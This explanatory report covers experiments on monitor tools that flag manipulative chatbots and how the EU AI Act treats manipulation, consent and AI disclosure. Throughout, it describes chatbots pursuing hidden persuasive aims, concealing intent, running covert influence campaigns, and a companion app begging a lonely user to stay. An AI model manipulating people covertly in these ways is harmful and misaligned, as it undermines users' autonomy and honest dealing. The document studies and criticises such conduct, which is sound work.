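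People made the choice the manipulative AI was promoting 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The 65.4 percent includes some people who would have made that choice anyway. The warden reduced the figure by 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. The 19-point reduction for hiring was not statistically significant. The jobs and funds were imaginary, but this is the best evidence that a tool reading an ordinary conversation can change what people decide. The researchers did not test whether people became better at detecting tactics themselves.

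Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations across 14 scenarios with language models playing the users. The warden cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent. A warden no more capable than the simulated user still cut it to 13.5 percent, and notes that explained the problem worked much better than a fixed alert. These ideas are worth testing on people, but the simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than the human participants did, and the researchers warn against using simulated users to estimate how susceptible people are.

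### False alarms and lost trust

In the other two decisions, where Wachowiak's participants talked to an honest AI, having a warden lowered the share who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. The investment task shows how this could happen. When a manipulative broker argued against the fund with the best expected return, the warden advised the user to stick with it. But when an honest broker recommended the same fund, the warden told another user, "Their leading question is designed to guide your response."

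Some of the extra caution was harmless. People who refused to give the honest coding assistant access to a folder often offered it the file it needed instead, which was arguably a better solution.

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how often chatbots manipulate people. Suppose all bad decisions are equally harmful and *p* is the share of conversations with a manipulative chatbot. For every 100 conversations, the warden prevents 35 × *p* bad decisions and causes 8.6 × (1 − *p*). The two numbers are equal when *p* = 8.6 ÷ 43.6, or about 20 percent. If fewer than one conversation in five is manipulative, a warden that is always on does more harm than good. If being manipulated is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to about 2 percent.

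These thresholds are rough because the study was small, but they suggest using a warden selectively. It might be worth switching on before making a large investment, but not when looking for a recipe.

False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, almost a third of the alerts came after replies in which the researchers had not asked for any tactic. Human readers found manipulation in only 2 percent of such replies, so most of these alerts were probably mistakes. Even accurate warnings lose their effect with repetition, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that varying their appearance slows this habituation. After people in a pilot study found a permanent panel of warnings overwhelming, Smith and colleagues made only the first notice compulsory to limit interruptions. Each of these experiments lasted a single session, so it is unknown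 whether the tools would still help after a month of daily use.

Protective tools may also reduce trust in honest chatbots. After Smith's team revealed the hidden aim, people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less. Those who had used DISARM had a larger drop in their belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind. The experiment didn't include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether participants would have rejected good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, some people who were warned of bias did reject good advice, even though the chatbot had instructions not to fabricate evidence or deceive them.

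### Whether a protective tool needs permission

A tool that changes how people respond to a chatbot is also influencing them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call it "a second layer of persuasion" and warn that someone with other motives could use the same method to steer people. A bank, for instance, could offer customers a free monitor that warned them whenever a chatbot recommended a rival's fund. Customers would find this hard to detect, because they would be using the monitor when they didn't trust their own judgement. Even a monitor built in good faith may be biased, and Wachowiak and colleagues point out that it could treat some values or groups of people as more suspect than others.

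People may also come to depend on a monitor that points out flaws in a chatbot's replies. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a corrective chatbot made people believe misinformation less but did not give them lasting skill at judging it for themselves. People who rely on a monitor might likewise be no better at finding flaws without it.

A monitor has to read the whole conversation, which may include details of someone's health, debts or marriage. It could also reveal which users are easiest to influence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore argue that the monitor should run on the user's own device and that independent auditors should check it. Their prototype, however, sent conversations to a model that the researchers hosted.

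None of the three teams directly asks whether people should have to agree to such a tool. They protect users' choice more narrowly, by letting them ignore its advice. That may be enough for a brief notice that a chatbot could be manipulative, which informs users without requiring much of them. A program that reads private messages and is meant to change how someone responds to them should need permission. The user should know who runs it, what it reads and what it is designed to detect, and be able to switch it off. Installing a browser extension after a clear explanation of these points would count as consent, but using a work chatbot would not if the employer had quietly enabled a monitor on it.

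Agreeing to use a monitor is also different from agreeing to be manipulated. Smith and colleagues worry that a tool like DISARM could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They say that designers should not treat continuing a conversation as evidence of consent to persuasion, and that people need a clear way out. They also say that if a user asks for the other side or says no, the chatbot should drop its hidden aim or hand the conversation to a system that doesn't have one. Otherwise the user has to keep resisting the same influence for as long as the conversation lasts.

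## What European law requires: disclosure, consent and the ban on manipulation

Smith and colleagues want a chatbot to drop its hidden aim once a user says no. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains no such rule. It requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI and bans manipulation likely to do serious harm. A separate EU regulation on political advertising requires consent, but only to the use of personal data. A chatbot can comply with all these rules while trying to change someone's mind without their knowledge or consent.

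### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It binds providers, who supply AI systems under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. Neither may supply or use a system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
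3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The decision causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained these elements in guidelines on prohibited practices published the same month. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

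Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and sounds too quiet to hear. A text-only chatbot can hardly use them, so manipulative and deceptive techniques matter more here. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

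The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission accepts that a system may learn from its training data to manipulate people, so an authority does not have to decide who, if anyone, is the persuader. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and it usually does not cover a chatbot's ordinary factual mistakes.

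In the Commission's interpretation, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Someone who doesn't realise that a chatbot is steering them arguably lacks that last piece of knowledge. The impairment must still be substantial, and authorities should normally judge it by the likely effect on an average member of the targeted group. They can consider a particular individual instead when the manipulation is closely tailored to that person.

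The fourth element, significant harm, excludes the most cases. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission would weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Steering a shopper towards a fitness tracker with a costly subscription, as one of the chatbots in Sabour's experiment did, would rarely qualify, but talking a pensioner into putting her savings into a fraudulent fund probably would. Harm can also count if it builds up over time rather than in a single conversation.

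A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission thinks the ban should be interpreted narrowly, partly because the fines are so large.

Telling people about a technique does not automatically make it lawful. According to Recital 29, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, the ban covers techniques people are unaware of and those they know about but still cannot "control or resist".

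### How consent enters the law

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) does not mention consent, which matters there only indirectly. Lawmakers did make consent decisive elsewhere in Article 5. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the article to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

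One route is medical treatment. Under Recital 29, the ban should not affect lawful treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follows the applicable law and medical standards. Explicit consent is the recital's example of such a standard. Consent is therefore one condition among several, and a dangerous technique that no competent clinician would use falls outside the exception even if the patient agrees to it. A legal representative can also give consent under the recital, so the person whose mind the treatment changes may not have agreed to it.

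The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. In its account, persuasion is open about the system's objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information. People know about the attempt to influence them and can freely choose whether to accept it. Manipulation is mostly covert, and people who don't know about it can't make that choice.

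The guidelines apply this to an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. The Commission says that the app is not manipulative if it operates transparently and users give free and informed consent. A learner cannot notice each stimulus, but she knows what kind of method the app uses and what it is for. Her consent is close to the definite permission that the smoker could give, but the Commission concludes that she was not manipulated, rather than that her consent excuses manipulation.

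That answer works for the language app, but the account does not distinguish awareness from consent. The guidelines do not settle the case of someone who knows about the attempt to persuade him but never agreed to it, like the man at the bus stop.

They do discuss a case much like the smoker's, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, including giving up smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Its reasoning does not consider whether the users agreed to the techniques. On this logic, Article 5(1)(a) would not stop a wellness app from using them on a smoker who had never asked to quit, although data protection or consumer law might. The Act mainly protects people from harm rather than protecting their right to decide who may influence them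 and how.

### The duty to identify an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply when this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in the circumstances. Some police work, such as undercover online investigations, is also exempt.

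The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how chatbots must disclose that they are AI. They must do so by the first interaction at the latest, and again whenever someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects repeated reminders where people are more likely to be misled or become attached, for example when getting health or financial advice or using a companion app.

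The exception for obvious cases is narrow. In the Commission's view, there should be "almost no doubt left" that the system is an AI, and providers cannot rely on the exception if its users include people to whom this is less obvious, such as children. The exception would cover a coding tool sold only to professional developers, or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game.

A public chatbot therefore needs a label even if nearly everyone already knows what it is. The rule also covers helpdesk and social media bots, which people can easily mistake for humans. The Commission says the rule is meant to help people make informed decisions and adjust their trust. Experiments suggest that labels will often do little to help people adjust their trust, at least when the chatbot argues from facts.

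Under the same rule, posters on r/ChangeMyView would have learned that they were speaking to an AI. Someone who ran a similar covert campaign in the EU today would probably break the rule. A research team might not, because the Act excludes AI systems built and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can tell that they are speaking to an AI, which would be pointless if the AI had to identify itself. Research ethics rules still apply, so whether such an experiment could go ahead would depend mainly on them.

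The Commission also intended companies to read the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content alongside the guidelines, according to *EU AI Act Update*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the code is voluntary and that following it does not conclusively prove compliance. As its name suggests, the code is about content, such as synthetic images and text, so it is less useful than the guidelines to a company that wants to know how its chatbot should introduce itself.

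The July 2026 amendments left the duty in Article 50(1) unchanged. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which has the same wording. The Parliament and Council did clarify who supervises which systems. The Commission's AI Office generally oversees systems whose provider, or another part of the same business, also made the underlying model. National authorities oversee most of the rest. If a political party built a chatbot on a model it rented from a company, a complaint about the chatbot would normally go to a national authority.

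The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action over a prohibited practice. The Commission's examples were therefore still predictions of how regulators and courts would apply the ban.

### Political advertising and consent to data use

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising requires more disclosure than Article 50(1) does. Political advertisements must be labelled as political and name their sponsor. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an advertiser that uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement must also tell those people the main criteria and the logic behind the choice. The Commission says this includes information about the use of AI.

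The regulation also requires consent. The Commission summarises three limits on online targeting. Advertisers may use only data they collected from the person concerned, and only with that person's explicit consent. They may not profile people using especially sensitive data, such as health or religion, or target anyone who is at least a year below the voting age.

A voter who ticks the box consents only to a use of her data, not to having her mind changed, and a voter who refuses can still receive the same advertisement as everybody else. The requirement protects privacy and makes some kinds of manipulation harder, but it would not do much to limit a chatbot's persuasive power, which depends little on tailoring. A chatbot can also ask people what they think and adapt to their answers, without having bought or stored any data about them beforehand.

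Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. It regulates advertising and related services, whatever technology produces the advertisement. If a campaign pays for an advertisement that invites people to chat with a bot, the advertisement must name its sponsor. The rules were written for finished messages, so they are harder to apply to a conversation that differs for each voter. A voter who follows a friend's link to the chatbot may also never see the advertisement.

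### Three chatbots under these rules

Suppose a campaign group runs a chatbot before a referendum on rent control and instructs it to argue for a yes vote and never admit that it is trying to persuade. Article 50(1) requires the chatbot to tell voters that it is an AI. The Commission adds that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as bookings or negotiations for someone, must disclose whom they act for. If a canvassing chatbot counts as an agent, voters would also learn the name of the campaign and could guess that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. But Article 50(1) contains nothing about whom an AI works for, so a court might not enforce the Commission's added requirement.

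The ban on manipulation would probably not apply to the referendum chatbot. If the chatbot told voters it was neutral, that would be a false statement about something important to them, and arguably a deceptive technique. Keeping quiet about its aim is less clearly deceptive. Either way, an authority would have to show significant harm, and it is hard to see what significant physical, psychological or financial harm a voter suffers by voting yes. The Commission's example of political influence is much more extreme, with a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent and pushes them towards violence. The referendum chatbot is probably legal, even though it doesn't meet the Commission's description of persuasion because it conceals its objective.

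A companion app is more exposed to the ban. Suppose a lonely woman says goodnight to hers, and it answers that it can't bear to be alone and begs her to stay. She knows it is an AI and can see that it is pleading, but under Recital 29 the ban can still apply if she cannot resist. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. It also describes one that uses human-like warmth to keep people engaged but falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

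One plea at bedtime would belong with the second example. If the app pleads every night for months, and she loses sleep and stops seeing her friends, the case begins to look like the first. An authority would still need to find a plausible link between the pleading and the harm, which is difficult when the person was already lonely. The provider could argue that it did not foresee the harm, but that defence would be weak if its own records showed people staying up all night.

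Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Commission considers that loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, because anyone may experience it. If the user were fourteen, this ban could apply, and the authority would not have to prove that the app had impaired her ability to make an informed decision. EU consumer law may be easier to use than either ban when the app's pleading is meant to sell something, such as another month's subscription. It forbids misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm.

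The app must also tell her that it is an AI, and because it is a companion, it probably has to remind her from time to time. These reminders are of little use if the pleading works on her even when she knows it comes from an AI.

The therapy bot is the easiest of the three to defend. A clinic treats a man for severe anxiety with a chatbot that sometimes uses techniques he won't notice, and he has explicitly agreed to this. Recital 29 protects the treatment if it follows the law and medical standards, but he must still know that he is talking to an AI. The protection weakens if the clinic departs from what he agreed to, for instance by having the bot recommend expensive products. The Commission gives this as an example of exploiting people with mental disabilities. An app that calls itself a therapist but offers no medical treatment could not rely on the recital's medical passage. It might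 still escape the ban, as the quit-smoking chatbot does, because it does no significant harm.

None of these provisions specifies how much the anxious patient has to understand. Silence or a buried clause doesn't count as "explicit" consent, but the recital doesn't say whether he must know each technique, the kinds of technique or only that some will be hidden. That is left to medical law and professional standards, which developed around human therapists.

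### Whether the law should require disclosure of intent

The referendum chatbot example shows a gap between the AI Act's two rules. One requires an operator to disclose that users are talking to an AI, which most chatbot users already know. The other applies only when serious harm is likely. Neither requires the operator to tell people that the chatbot is trying to persuade them, although in the British experiment this information helped people resist and the AI label did not.

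Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose filling the gap with the logic of the political advertising regulation. Operators would have to disclose what a chatbot is trying to achieve and how, as well as the fact that it is an AI. They argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed, and a label naming only the source doesn't reveal that purpose. The proposal also fits the Commission's account of persuasion, which already includes openness about a system's objectives, and would make that openness a legal duty.

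A Californian law passed in 2018 is a partial precedent for singling out bots used to persuade. It forbids using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity, and thereby about the content of a message, in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It is narrower than Article 50(1), which applies whatever the chatbot is for. However, the operator can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, without disclosing its purpose.

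One objection to a duty to disclose intent is that people will stop reading the notices. The Commission already worries about "banner blindness" with AI labels, and a second notice could make it worse. Operators could at least combine both notices in one sentence that takes no longer to read than many existing labels, such as "I'm an AI working for the Yes campaign, and I'll be trying to win your vote."

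The duty to disclose would also burden persuaders who have nothing to hide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people and build support for policies, and disclosure could reduce their influence and public goodwill too. A health ministry whose chatbot encourages vaccination might reasonably fear this. However, a ministry that can persuade people only while they think it is neutral is relying on a false impression. Only the good it achieves could justify that, and a dishonest campaign would make the same argument.

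Operators could lie about their aims, so somebody would have to audit the notices. This is easier with chatbots than with human canvassers, because a chatbot's aims are often written in its instructions, which an auditor can compare with the notice. The check is less reliable if the operator has trained the chatbot to favour one side, because its instructions may not show this bias.

The hardest objection concerns what counts as an intention to persuade. Almost any helpful chatbot will sometimes recommend exercise or advise against a scam, and a notice on every such conversation would be useless. A flattering chatbot may influence people without any set aim. Article 5(1)(a) covers unintended influence because it applies to a system's effects as well as its objectives, but an operator cannot disclose an effect it has not discovered.

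A workable duty would probably have to be narrower. It could apply when an operator instructs or trains a chatbot to promote a particular candidate, policy or product, and require the chatbot to begin by stating that aim and who set it. This would cover the referendum chatbot and a shopping assistant with sponsored products. It would leave out ordinary advice and most flattery, which regulators would have to address through the design of the chatbot. It would also still be only a duty to inform, so after disclosing its aim, the chatbot could try to persuade the voter without waiting for her to agree.
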